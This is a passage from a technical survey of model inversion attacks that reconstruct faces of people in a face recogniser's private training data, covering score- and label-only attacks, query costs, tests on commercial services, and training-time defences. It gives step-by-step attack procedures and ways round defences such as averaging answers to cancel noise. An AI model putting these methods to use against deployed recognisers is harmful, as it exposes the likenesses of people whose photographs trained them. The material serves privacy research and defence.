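This limits the value of checking a reconstruction with a second model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an attacker with several target models could attack them all to check a reconstruction, but Ho and colleagues found that a second network trained on the same people often misidentifies failed reconstructions as the target. An independent face recogniser would be less likely to make the same mistake, but without a photograph of person 17 it cannot confirm that a face is hers. The attacker could still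 use it to check whether searches that started from different faces ended at the same one. Agreement would be encouraging but far from proof, because all the searches could have converged on the same misleading pattern.

### Comparing attacks that select differently

Published comparisons often mix attacks that use selection with attacks that don't. When Struppek and colleagues compared Plug & Play with older attacks, they scored all 50 images per person that each older attack generated, but only the best 50 of 200 from Plug & Play. VMI trailed by 26.8 percentage points and GMI by 75. If final selection added 13.5 points here too, it accounts for about half of the gap to VMI but less than a fifth of the gap to GMI.

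MIBench has the same problem. According to Qiu and colleagues, of the attacks in their toolbox, only Plug & Play, Mirror and the label-only attack BREPMI score the starting vectors, and only Plug & Play uses final selection. On the larger FaceScrub images, subtracting 13.5 points from Plug & Play's 91.3% would leave it at about 78%, below IF-GMI's 81.5%. This estimate is rough because the benchmark attacked a different network and kept only five images per person.

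A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of candidates and the same final test. The test needs only the finished images and the target model's confidence scores, so it works with any generator or loss. Struppek and colleagues used the test for every attack when choosing which faces to print side by side, but not when calculating the accuracies.

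## Attacks that see only scores or labels, and their cost in queries

The final selection test in Plug & Play sends 20,000 cropped images per person through the target model. On the attacker's own machine, this takes only computing time. If the model runs on its owner's server, each image is a query that the owner can charge for, record or refuse to answer. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call, so the test alone would cost at least $20 per person.

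The search would need far more queries, because the server returns scores without gradients. Estimating the gradient takes two queries per number, as in the 2015 pixel attack, so each update to StyleGAN's 512 numbers takes 1,024 queries. Plug & Play's 10,000 updates would need more than ten million queries, or about $10,000 for one person. Practical black-box attacks therefore do extra computation on the attacker's machine wherever that saves queries.

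### Genetic search over latent vectors

The black-box version of *MIRROR* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2022) needs only one number per query, the target model's confidence in the chosen person.

1. The attacker generates a large pool of faces with a public StyleGAN, queries the target model with them, and keeps the latent vectors that score highest for person 17.
2. The best vector passes unchanged into the next generation.
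3. For every other place in that generation, the attacker draws two parents, favouring those with high scores. If the parents score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the child takes each of its numbers from the first parent with probability $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$.
4. The attacker makes small random changes to some of the child's numbers, then limits all of them to their usual range so that the face stays realistic.
5. The attacker queries the model with the new faces and repeats from step 2 until a score passes a threshold or the generations run out.

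Mixing two vectors helps only if the resulting face combines features of the two original faces. An and colleagues therefore search StyleGAN's intermediate vectors $w$, as Plug & Play does. Li and colleagues count 100,000 queries for the attack's first pool, which the attacker can reuse for every person, and 20,000 more for each person.

### Reinforcement learning

RLB-MI, from Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, trains a small network, called an agent, to propose latent vectors. The agent sees the current vector $s$ and answers with another vector $a$, and the search moves to a mixture of the two:

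$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha)\,a$$

The agent then receives a reward based on the target model's confidence in the images made from $s'$ and $a$:

$$2\log p_c(s') + 2\log p_c(a) + 8\log\max\Big\{\epsilon,\; p_c(s') - \max_{j\neq c}p_j(s')\Big\}$$

The last term has the largest weight and rewards a clear lead over the highest-scoring other class. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm defined when there is no lead. The agent stores past answers so it can train on the same query more than once.

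In their main experiments, Han and colleagues set $\alpha = 0$ and allowed one move per episode. The starting vector then drops out of the mixture, so the agent learns to produce a good vector in a single guess. Training takes 40,000 episodes with two queries each, or 80,000 queries per person. But with $\alpha = 0$ the vectors $s'$ and $a$ are identical, so an attacker could halve the number of queries by sending each image only once.

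RLB-MI reached 79.3% attack accuracy on a face recogniser for 1,000 people from CelebA, compared with 53.0% for Mirror using the same generator. Its accuracy peaked after about 25,000 training episodes on a model that recognises 50 people and after 36,000 on one that recognises 200, then fell. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. Li and colleagues found badly distorted RLB-MI images that the evaluation classifier accepted with high confidence, so some of the attack's reported successes are false positives. A later paper, *PPO-MI* (2025), uses a different learning algorithm and reports better query efficiency.

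### Boundary repulsion with labels alone

A label-only attacker cannot tell a weak likeness from a strong one if both get the label "person 17". *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BREP-MI, an attack based on the idea that a good likeness lies inside the region of latent space that gets this label, far from its boundary.

1. The attacker generates random faces until the target model labels one as person 17. Its latent vector $z$ is the starting point.
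2. They pick 32 random points on a sphere of radius $R = 2$ around $z$ and query the model with the face at each point.
3. If some points get another label, the attacker moves $z$ away from them. They undo the move if the new $z$ falls outside the region.
4. If all 32 points get the label "person 17", the attacker multiplies the radius by 1.3.
5. The attack ends when 1,000 attempts in a row have failed to fit a sphere of the current radius inside the region.

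The direction in step 3 is

$$\hat{g}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Phi(z+Ru_n)\,u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the direction from the centre to point $n$, and $\Phi$ is 0 if that point has the right label and −1 if it does not. Only the wrongly labelled points contribute, and each moves $z$ opposite to its $u_n$.

### Why accuracy falls after too many queries

Kahla and colleagues found that attack accuracy rises steeply with the query budget and then starts to fall. As the sphere grows, accuracy follows the same pattern in their results for 300 people from CelebA.

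| Radius reached | People | Average iterations so far | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 300 | 37 | 23.0% |
| 4.39 | 300 | 157 | 56.0% |
| 7.43 | 300 | 336 | 71.7% |
| 9.65 | 291 | 503 | 77.7% |
| 12.55 | 213 | 747 | 80.3% |
| 16.31 | 61 | 940 | 70.5% |
| 21.21 | 5 | 1,122 | 60.0% |

They attribute the fall to the quality of the estimated direction. If the target model were linear, the boundary would be flat, and the estimate would approach the true gradient as the radius $R$ grew. For a curved boundary, their error bound includes one term that shrinks as $1/R^2$ and another that grows as $R^2$. A very small sphere barely touches the boundary, while a very large one crosses it in many places, and the average of those crossings is a poor guide to the direction of the centre.

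The generator may also contribute. If its latent vector has 100 random numbers, as GMI's does, its typical length is about 10. Most points on a sphere of radius 16 then lie further out than any vector used to train the generator, so their labels may have little to do with faces. The size of the fall is uncertain, since each row covers different people and the last covers only five. But Kahla and colleagues saw the pattern with every model and dataset they tried, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

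An attacker cannot find the peak, because that requires real photographs or an evaluation classifier. They could perhaps choose a stopping radius by practising on their own face recogniser. The loss from running too long is small, because the attack reaches the largest radii for few people. The complete attack scored 75.7%.

### Training a copy of the target model

An attacker can also use the answers to train a copy of the target model, called a surrogate, and attack that with full white-box access. The obvious method is to train the surrogate on public photographs labelled by the target model. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) reports an attack accuracy of only 5.9% for this method. Some people in the private training data resemble hardly anyone in the public photographs, so the surrogate has almost no examples for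 them.

Their own attack, LOKT, trains a conditional GAN to produce the missing examples.

1. The generator makes a face for a requested class, such as person 17.
2. The target model labels it, perhaps as person 240.
3. A classifier attached to the discriminator learns that this face belongs to person 240.
4. The generator uses the classifier's gradients to make its next faces for person 17 more likely to get that label.

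This raised accuracy from 5.9% to 42.1% with the same white-box attack on the surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues then had the target model label another 500,000 generated faces, trained three larger surrogates on them, and attacked the surrogates with PLG-MI. This reached 93.9%, compared with 73.9% for BREP-MI and 99.0% for PLG-MI using the target model's weights.

A surrogate trained only on labels can still distinguish a strong likeness from a weak one. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by citing earlier findings that networks first learn patterns shared by many examples. A face that fits the common pattern for person 17 therefore tends to get high confidence from the surrogate, and usually from the target model too.

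The small gap to the white-box attack depends on well-matched public data. With public photographs from FFHQ instead of CelebA, LOKT fell to 62.1%, while PLG-MI with the real weights still reached 95.0%.

### A surrogate from 2,500 answers

Li and colleagues' SMILE attack uses confidence scores and far fewer queries. The attacker queries the target model with 2,500 generated faces and trains a surrogate to reproduce the scores. The surrogate starts as a public face recogniser trained on other people, and the attacker retrains only its last two layers because 2,500 examples are too few to retrain the whole network without damaging it.

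The main difficulty is again people with no examples. Li and colleagues attacked a model that recognises 8,631 people from the VGGFace2 dataset. When they used 2,500 faces from an FFHQ generator, 84% of those people were never the top prediction. With 20,000 faces, the share was still 54%. SMILE gets information about these people from lower positions in the score lists. It gives more weight to examples whose predicted person rarely appears among the ten highest scores, and trains three versions of the last layers with a penalty for agreeing too closely.

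The surrogate is still a poor copy. One version recognised 20% of private test photographs, up from 7% with plain copying. But the attacker needs it only for a starting point, which comes from running white-box Mirror on the surrogate. A gradient-free search then improves the result with 1,000 queries to the real model. A second surrogate recognised only 7% of the photographs but led to slightly better reconstructions than the first, so a surrogate's accuracy does not reliably predict how useful it is.

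### Queries, prices and accuracy

The prices below assume $0.001 per query. In the VGGFace2 tests, Li and colleagues attacked 49 people using a generator trained on FFHQ. The CelebA model recognises 1,000 people, and the public photographs used to attack it also came from CelebA, which makes the attack easier. The accuracies are therefore comparable only within each setting.

| Attack | Answer used | Queries for one person | Queries for 50 people | Price for one person | Private data | Attack accuracy |
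|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | scores | 120,000 | 1.1 million | $120 | VGGFace2 | 44.9% |
| RLB-MI | scores | 80,000 | 4 million | $80 | VGGFace2 | 63.3% |
| SMILE | scores | 3,500 | 52,500 | $3.50 | VGGFace2 | 69% to 74% |
| BREP-MI | label | about 60,000 | about 3 million | $60 | CelebA | 73.9% |
| LOKT | label | 12.7 million | 12.7 million | $12,660 | CelebA | 93.9% |

SMILE's advantage over RLB-MI is much clearer in queries than in accuracy. With a CelebA generator, SMILE scored 44.2% on the same VGGFace2 model and RLB-MI scored 42.9%, a difference of less than one person out of 49.

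The figure for BREP-MI comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who counted almost 18 million queries for 300 people, or almost 60,000 each. Kahla and colleagues report only 10,000 to 16,000 per person, which matches the number needed to reach a radius of 7.43 or 9.65 at 32 queries per iteration. The final 1,000 failed attempts add 32,000 queries, which probably explains most of the difference. An attacker who stopped earlier would avoid most of the queries and lose little accuracy.

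Nguyen and colleagues conclude that LOKT needs 30% fewer queries than BREP-MI, but this holds only because they attacked 300 people. LOKT uses the same number of queries to build its surrogate whether the attacker wants one face or a thousand. It needs fewer queries than BREP-MI only above about 210 people, and for a single face it needs roughly 200 times as many.

### What scores, short lists and labels reveal

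Most search-based attacks use only some of the scores that the target model returns for each query. Mirror uses only the target class's score, and RLB-MI also uses the highest score among the other classes. SMILE learns from the full list, which may be why it needs so few queries.

In *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, Yang, Chang and Liang (2019) train a network to turn full lists of scores back into images. This suits an attacker who has obtained the scores for somebody else's photograph. To reconstruct a person from the training data, other researchers gave the network an artificial list with 100% for that person and zero for everyone else. Attack accuracy on CelebA was 1.7% in tests by Kahla and colleagues and 11.1% in tests by Han and colleagues.

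If a service returns only the top five scores, Mirror gets no useful information from the faces it submits until one of them puts the target, person 17, on the list. From then on, her score guides the search as well as a full list would. SMILE would lose the lower scores, which it uses to get information about people with few examples. Neither Han and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested shortened lists, so it is unknown how much protection they give. Shortened lists probably slow the start of an attack more than the rest of it.

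Returning only labels instead of scores gives limited protection when a model classifies few people. On three CelebA models, Han and colleagues found that RLB-MI, which uses scores, was only 7 to 8 points more accurate than BREP-MI, which uses only labels. Mirror, which also uses scores, was 16 to 19 points less accurate than BREP-MI. The search method evidently affected accuracy more than access to scores did.

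Returning only labels protects much better when the model covers thousands of people, because BREP-MI cannot start until a random face gets the target person's label. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a label-only attacker should target the people who are easiest to attack. When they attacked the people whose labels came up most often, they reached 16% to 39% with 2,500 labels and the surrogate that copied the model more closely.

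Some people are easy targets whichever generator the attacker uses. Li and colleagues listed the 300 most frequent labels for a CelebA generator and for an FFHQ generator. The two lists had 47 people in common, while two random lists would share about ten.

### Changing or limiting the answers

The Stealthy Shield Defense (2025), one of the defences that Fang and colleagues cite, alters the model's outputs to reduce the conditional mutual information

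$$I(X;\hat{Y}\mid Y)$$

This measures how much the answer $\hat{Y}$ reveals about the input $X$ to someone who already knows the true class $Y$. If it were zero, every photograph of person 17 would produce answers with the same distribution, so an attacker could not use differences in score to find a better likeness of her. Qiu and colleagues cite other defences of this kind, including "prediction purification" and a one-parameter method based on differential privacy.

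If a defence of this kind leaves the predicted label unchanged, an attacker can ignore the scores and run BREP-MI or LOKT exactly as before. Changing the scores can therefore increase the number of queries an attack needs, but it cannot push the success rate below what labels alone allow. A defence that also changes labels avoids this limit but gives ordinary users some wrong answers.

Random noise makes each answer less reliable. Li and colleagues tested two networks with MID, a training-time defence that also adds noise whenever the network runs. With a CelebA generator, Plug & Play, which had access to the weights, reached 94% and 84%, while SMILE reached 14% and 6%. The noise disrupted SMILE's final search so much that Li and colleagues left that stage out.

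An attacker can partly overcome noise by making more queries. If the noise is independent in each answer, averaging $n$ answers to the same image divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many queries. This may be why RLB-MI, with 80,000 queries, beat SMILE in three of the four tests against MID. A service could prevent this averaging by returning a stored answer whenever someone repeats an image, but the attacker could then average over slightly different images.

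A query limit slows some attacks far more than others. At 60 queries a minute, SMILE would need about an hour for one person, RLB-MI 22 hours and LOKT almost five months. A limit per minute therefore stops only the attacks that need the most queries, unless the owner also caps the total. Kahla and colleagues note that some services ban users for unusually high volumes. Li and colleagues add that a provider could easily spot the long series of similar faces that a search for one person produces. The first 2,500 queries in SMILE show varied faces and would be harder to notice.

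### Tests on commercial services

An and colleagues tried Mirror on the face recognition services of Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. They uploaded photographs of eight people from VGGFace2, then attacked the resulting recognisers through the services' normal interfaces. Both services identified every reconstruction as the intended person, and a separate recogniser did so for more than half. Yang and colleagues' inversion network scored close to zero on both measures. The attack on Azure took about 2,000 queries, or $2 at $0.001 each, and An and colleagues report that no abnormal behaviour was detected.

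These tests show that a commercial interface can reveal enough for an attack, but the task was easy because a reconstructed face only had to look more like the target than like seven other people. The researchers had enrolled all eight people themselves, so they did not expose any customer's data. The RLB-MI, BREP-MI, LOKT and SMILE attacks all ran on laboratory models, where nobody limits or monitors queries. Li and colleagues allowed 120,000 queries per target on a model that recognises thousands of people and still identified fewer than half of their targets, so Mirror would probably need far more than 2,000 queries against a large commercial system.

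## What makes a model leak label and feature information

How much information a network can leak depends on how its owner trained it, while an attacker's access and budget limit how much of that information they can recover. One view is that a network leaks because it retains too much information about its training images. Two newer accounts put more weight on which features the network uses and on whether its gradients follow directions that keep an image realistic.

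### What a classifier has to learn

Label information distinguishes one class from the others, while feature information describes what the members of a class look like. If a network is trained to recognise only two people and one of them has a beard, it can classify every image correctly from the beard alone, without encoding noses, eyes or skin tone. An attack on it may then return a beard on an average face. Adding a second bearded man would require the network to use other features as well, so a network with more classes usually has to encode more about each face.

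Identifying one of 530 people takes only $\log_2 530$, or about 9 bits, far less information than a photograph contains. But networks often keep more information than their task requires, so an owner cannot use the task alone to determine what a network leaks. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) cites research in which an adversary used a network's internal representations to infer attributes unrelated to its task, or even to reconstruct records.

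In an attack that uses a generator, the target model provides only a measure of how strongly an image matches one class rather than another. The generator supplies the general appearance of this kind of image, so some details of a convincing reconstruction, such as skin texture, may come entirely from the generator.

### The knowledge extraction score

Struppek and colleagues introduced the knowledge extraction score in their work on label smoothing, to measure how much an attack recovers of what separates the classes. They attack the target model, train a new classifier $S$ on the reconstructions alone, and test it on the $n$ private training photographs $x_i$ with their true classes $y_i$:

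$$\xi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k S_k(x_i) = y_i\Big]$$

The table gives the paper's results for Plug & Play attacks on ResNet-152 networks, with 50 reconstructions per person and a ResNet-50 as the new classifier. Guessing would score 0.2% on FaceScrub and 0.1% on CelebA. MID and BiDO are defences meant to limit how much of the image a network retains.

| Training of the target model | FaceScrub: attack accuracy | FaceScrub: extraction score | CelebA: attack accuracy | CelebA: extraction score |
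|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 61.2% | 81.8% | 59.8% |
| Positive label smoothing | 95.2% | 71.0% | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| Negative label smoothing | 14.3% | 16.5% | 26.4% | 7.1% |
| MID | 92.0% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 70.9% |
| BiDO | 45.4% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 60.6% |

On FaceScrub, BiDO halved attack accuracy but lowered the extraction score by only two points. The reconstructions looked less like the right people (their FaceNet distance rose from 0.71 to 0.91), but a new classifier could still learn from them to tell those people apart. MID raised the extraction score by 12 points and left attack accuracy and FaceNet distance almost unchanged. Even the 16.5% for negative smoothing is nearly 90 times the rate for guessing.

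A high score does not prove that anyone would recognise the faces. The new classifier might rely on patterns too faint for people to see, if those patterns also occur in real photographs. The score probably also depends on variety, because 50 nearly identical images of a person are poor training data.

Struppek and colleagues attribute the effect of label smoothing to how the target model arranges its classes. In the second-to-last layer, positive smoothing pulls photographs of the same person together and pushes different people apart, which should guide the attack's search more clearly. Negative smoothing leaves the classes overlapping. But positive smoothing also raised test accuracy on CelebA from 87.1% to 95.1%, so the network may leak more simply because it recognises people better.

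### Dependence between images and representations

MID and BiDO rest on the idea that a network leaks when its internal representations depend too strongly on its input images. MID penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the two. BiDO penalises a different measure, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z) = \Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\psi(Z)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(X)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(Z)\big]^\top\Big\|^2$$

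Here $X$ is the image, $Z$ is the list of activations in one layer, and $\phi$ and $\psi$ are non-linear transformations. HSIC is zero if the activations are independent of the image, because the two terms are then equal, and large if similar images tend to produce similar activations. BiDO also rewards dependence between the activations and the labels, so that the network can still classify.

A third defence, TL-DMI, starts with a network trained on public images and trains only its later layers on the private data. Its developers argue that fewer weights then encode private information.

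Torp, Smith and Breuer tested this view in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*. They trained ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub, measured HSIC after each of the four main blocks of layers, and ran the Plug & Play attack against the networks.

| Defence | Test accuracy | HSIC after blocks 1 to 4 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 71.7, 72.3, 72.7, 72.7 | 88.2% |
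| BiDO, standard settings | 92.8% | 73.7, 73.7, 73.7, 73.6 | 78.0% |
| MID | 95.0% | 71.5, 72.6, 72.8, 62.0 | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 71.7, 72.5, 72.9, 72.6 | 19.0% |
| BiDO, altered settings | 94.0% | 2.2, 1.3, 9.3, 71.8 | 81.5% |

TL-DMI cut attack accuracy from 88.2% to 19.0%, while HSIC stayed practically the same. BiDO is supposed to reduce HSIC, but with its standard settings it slightly increased it. When Torp and colleagues changed the settings so that HSIC fell, the network became slightly easier to attack.

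This is good evidence that these defences do not work by lowering HSIC, but weaker evidence that dependence is irrelevant. The altered BiDO network had low HSIC only in its first three blocks. The value was still 71.8 in the last block, which feeds the classifier, so the network may have passed on all the information an attacker needs. HSIC is also just one measure of dependence, and two networks with equal values can retain different information about a face.

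### Networks that memorise random labels

If memorisation caused this kind of leakage, a network that had only memorised its training data should be easy to invert. Torp and colleagues randomly shuffled the FaceScrub labels and trained networks until they reproduced more than 99% of the shuffled labels, with a test accuracy of 0.1%. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the faces' appearance, the networks could learn them only by memorising the label of each photograph.

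Plug & Play failed on the networks trained on random labels. For ResNet-152, the average FaceNet distance from a reconstruction to the nearest photograph in the class was 1.249, compared with 0.768 for a network trained on the true labels. The figures for ResNet-18 were almost the same. Torp and colleagues did not report attack accuracy because it has no clear meaning when the labels are random.

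They conclude that rote memorisation does not drive leakage. But shuffling the labels also removes the likeness shared by the images in each class, which is what the attack reconstructs. "Person 17" becomes a random collection of different people, so even a perfect class-level attack would have no common face to recover. The experiment shows that memorising photographs is not enough for Plug & Play to succeed, but an attack that solves for individual training images might still recover some of them.

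### Pixels the network never saw

Torp and colleagues also trained a network on images with almost all their pixels missing. To choose which pixels to remove, they put a layer in front of a recogniser to multiply each pixel by an adjustable number, and penalised these numbers so that most fell to zero. They then discarded the recogniser, blanked out the zeroed positions in every photograph and trained a new network on what was left, so it never received the pixels at those positions.

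For ResNet-152, this removed 97.8% of the pixels. Test accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.0%, so the researchers also stopped training an ordinary network early to give it a similar accuracy. They repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, where 97.2% of the pixels were missing.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy, Plug & Play | Attack accuracy, IF-GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, pixels missing | 91.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% |
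| ResNet-152, stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18, pixels missing | 89.2% | 54.6% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-18, stopped early | 89.0% | 62.0% | 89.7% |

Removing nearly all the pixels barely affected the attacks on ResNet-152, but it lowered attack accuracy on ResNet-18 by 7 and 10 points, which is modest protection.

However, the remaining 2.2% of the pixels hold more than 2.2% of the information, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are very similar. In a 224 by 224 image, 2.2% is about 1,100 pixels. Spread evenly, they would form a thumbnail of roughly 33 by 33, which can be enough for a person to recognise a face. The training procedure had also selected the positions most useful for telling these people apart.

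The generator can fill in the rest because it already encodes what skin, hair and eyes look like, so the attacker needs the network only to determine which face to produce. Torp and colleagues give this explanation and use it to criticise a family of privacy guarantees. These set a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the training data, meaning an estimate that is right on average whatever the true values are. The missing pixels had no influence on the network, so no unbiased estimate of them exists and the guarantee for them is as strong as it can be. But an attacker with a generator makes biased guesses, which lean towards ordinary faces, and the guarantee does not cover those. Limits on how much better the attacker can do than someone guessing without the network, such as the differential privacy bounds, avoid this problem.

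### Features that people cannot see

Torp and colleagues propose that the important difference between networks is which features they use. Robust features, such as the shape of a jaw, are visible and survive small changes to the image. Non-robust features are patterns too faint for people to see. They also help to identify the class, even in new photographs, but tiny changes to the image destroy them. A network that relies on non-robust features has plenty of label information, but little of it describes what a person looks like.

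They estimated how much a network relies on such features by measuring its robust accuracy, the share of images it still classifies correctly after an adversary has changed every pixel value by up to $\epsilon$. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. At the usual $\epsilon$ of 0.031, about 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, robust accuracy was at or near zero for every network, defended or not, so they tried much smaller changes. At $\epsilon = 0.0005$, robust accuracy on FaceScrub was 89.9% for the undefended ResNet-152, 84.7% for BiDO, 77.0% for MID and 0% for TL-DMI. The accuracy of model inversion attacks on these networks follows the same order.

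They then fitted a regression to 18 networks, which covered two datasets, two architectures and the three defences as well as no defence. It predicts attack accuracy $A$ from test accuracy $T$ and robust accuracy $R_\epsilon$:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 R_{0.0025} + \beta_3 R_{0.0005} + \beta_4 R_{0.00001} + e$$

The regression explained 93% of the variation in Plug & Play's accuracy, adjusted for the number of predictors, with an average error of 4.7 percentage points. Test accuracy explained almost no further variation once the regression included robust accuracy.

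That is a very close fit, but the equation has five adjustable parameters for 18 networks, and many of the networks are closely related. When attack accuracy was measured with IF-GMI, which is stronger against most of these networks, the same regression explained 63% of the variance and the average error doubled to 9.6 points. Some networks also depart from the pattern. Among the ResNet-18 networks trained on CelebA, those defended with BiDO and TL-DMI had nearly the same attack accuracy (14.6% and 15.3%), but their robust accuracies at $\epsilon = 0.0005$ were 39.4% and 2.8%.

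The relation was much weaker for defences designed to disrupt the attacker's gradients, as Torp and colleagues had expected. However, Smith and colleagues later extended the relation to more defences.

### A randomised experiment

A regression cannot show that non-robust features cause privacy, so Torp and colleagues changed the features deliberately. They reversed adversarial training, a standard way to make networks robust. Normally, researchers alter a photograph of person 17 until the network classifies it as another person, then train the network to label the altered photograph "person 17". This teaches the network to ignore the faint pattern.

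In anti-adversarial training, the altered photograph gets the other person's label instead.

1. The algorithm draws a photograph $x$ of person 17 and picks another person at random, such as person 240.
2. It finds a tiny change $\delta$ that makes the current network favour person 240. In the main FaceScrub setting, no pixel value changes by more than 0.00015.
3. It trains the network to call the original photograph "person 17" and the altered one "person 240".

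The two photographs look identical, so the network can satisfy both demands only by using the invisible pattern. With $y$ as the true label and $y'$ as the substitute, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y')$$

Torp and colleagues randomly assigned ten ResNet-152 networks to ordinary training ($\lambda = 0$) or anti-adversarial training ($\lambda = 0.04$), five to each, and trained them on FaceScrub. Average attack accuracy was 84% for the ordinary networks and 6.5% for the anti-adversarial ones. The average FaceNet distance was also higher for the anti-adversarial networks, at 1.22 compared with 0.79, so the evaluation classifier alone does not explain the difference in accuracy.

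With the extra term, the network in the main comparison had a test accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 95.8% without it. But it also became extremely fragile, and changes of 0.00001 per pixel value, far below one brightness step in an ordinary image file, reduced its accuracy to 11.9%.

Torp and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mejia and colleagues that found the opposite effect. In that study, adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, made low-resolution inversion attacks succeed where they had previously failed.

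The experiment shows that the extra term makes the attack less successful. It is less clear whether the term also removes feature information from the weights, because both measures score only what the attacker found. Torp and colleagues kept the ordinary loss because they could not reach competitive accuracy on faces with non-robust features alone, so their networks probably still use some visible features.

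On a DenseNet-169 trained anti-adversarially on CelebA, the Plug & Play attack reached 8.6% and the stronger IF-GMI attack reached 38.9%. Without the extra term, they reached 50.3% and 82.0%. The term did protect the model, but testing with Plug & Play alone would have greatly exaggerated the protection.

The measured effect of TL-DMI also depends on the metric. Ho and colleagues had found that defences like TL-DMI lower attack accuracy far more than they lower the share of reconstructions that Gemini accepts. Much of the drop that Torp and colleagues attribute to non-robust features could therefore be a drop in how many reconstructions evaluation classifiers accept, with little change in how many faces look right.

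### Gradients that point along realistic images

Realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that inversion works better when more of the target model's gradient, which guides the search, lies along this manifold. They use the alignment score to measure how much of the gradient does.

The gradient of the attacker's loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits $o_i$:

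$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}\,\nabla_x o_i$$

The attacker controls the weights by choosing a loss, but training determines the logit gradients. Peng and colleagues could therefore test the hypothesis by training networks whose logit gradients lie closer to the manifold. To the usual classification loss they added a reward, weighted by $\beta$, for the alignment of the summed logit gradients:

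$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \beta\,\frac{\big\|P_x \sum_i \nabla_x o_i\big\|}{\big\|\sum_i \nabla_x o_i\big\|}$$

The matrix $P_x$ projects onto the realistic directions around a training image $x$. These directions were estimated with the image decoder from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, because the network's owner does not know which generator an attacker will use. The decoder gives 256 directions for an image with 12,288 pixel values, so a random gradient would score about 0.14. An ordinary face recogniser scored 0.175.

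As alignment rose, the success of a GMI variant first increased slightly and then fell below its starting point. The distance to the nearest private image shrank and then grew, which also indicates that the attack improved before it weakened. Attack accuracy followed a similar pattern on another architecture. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the recogniser's test accuracy, which declined throughout.

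A gain of three points is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, especially since only a single attack was run on each network. But the networks became easier to invert while getting worse at recognising people, which the usual link between accuracy and leakage does not predict. In a separate test on networks saved at different stages of ordinary training, alignment stayed roughly constant as accuracy rose, so it seems to measure something other than accuracy.

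Peng and colleagues tested the hypothesis only on 64-by-64-pixel images of 100 people. At 224 by 224 pixels, the table of directions for each image would be about 150 times larger. They also say they do not know why better alignment reduces accuracy.

### Hidden or absent features

The manifold explanation fits well with the explanation based on non-robust features. A network that relies on faint patterns should have gradients that point mostly along those patterns, and a generator cannot follow those gradients.

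Suppose a network's logit for person 17 is

$$o = a\,r + b\,n$$

where $r$ measures the width of the jaw and $n$ the strength of a faint pattern, and the two correspond to perpendicular directions in pixel space. The alignment score is then $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ for a generator that can change only the jaw. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, it is about 0.1. The search can still move the jaw in the right direction, because the generator filters out the pattern, although a real search has other noise that may drown out such a weak signal. If $a = 0$, the network holds no information about the jaw and no search can recover it. An unsuccessful attack looks the same in both cases.

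Averaging the gradient over many transformed copies of an image gives some evidence about which case applies, because it reduces noise without changing the network. Peng and colleagues tried this on defended ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub. Averaging raised the accuracy of the Plug & Play attack from 25.1% to 47.8% against TL-DMI and from 35.1% to 62.6% against BiDO, but only from 8.4% to 10.6% against negative label smoothing. Without averaging, the attack reached 57.9% on an undefended network. TL-DMI and BiDO had evidently left much usable information in the network that the plain attack missed. For negative label smoothing, the small gain could mean either that little information was left or that averaging was the wrong way to recover it. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Torp and colleagues report averaged attacks on anti-adversarially trained networks.

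## Whether defences remove information or make the search harder

Gradient averaging did not settle how much information about faces remains in a network trained with negative label smoothing. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues instead changed the attack's loss and step size. Attack accuracy on a network with this defence rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, so the defence had left much of the information in the network. Other defences were more resistant to the same changes.

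### How the defences change training

The defences in this section all act during training, so an attacker who steals the weights cannot simply switch them off, as he could an output filter.

MID and BiDO penalise dependence between the image and the network's activations, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private data. Their developers expected these defences to leave less private information in the network, but *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* attributes their effect to non-robust features. MIDRE, which has a similar aim, blanks out random parts of the training photographs so that the network trains on fewer complete faces.

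The remaining defences interfere with the search more directly. RoLSS removes skip connections, which add a block's input $x$ to its output $F(x)$. With a skip connection, the derivative of the block is

$$I + F'(x)$$

and the identity matrix $I$ gives the attacker's gradient a route past the block. Without it, the gradient has to pass through $F'(x)$ alone. RoLSS does this in the last stage of the network, and a variant called RoLSS-SSF only weakens the connection.

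Trap-MID trains the network to recognise a hidden trigger pattern for each person, so that any image containing the pattern for person 17 gets her label. An attacker's search for her face should then drift towards the trigger, which raises the score for her label without making the image look like her.

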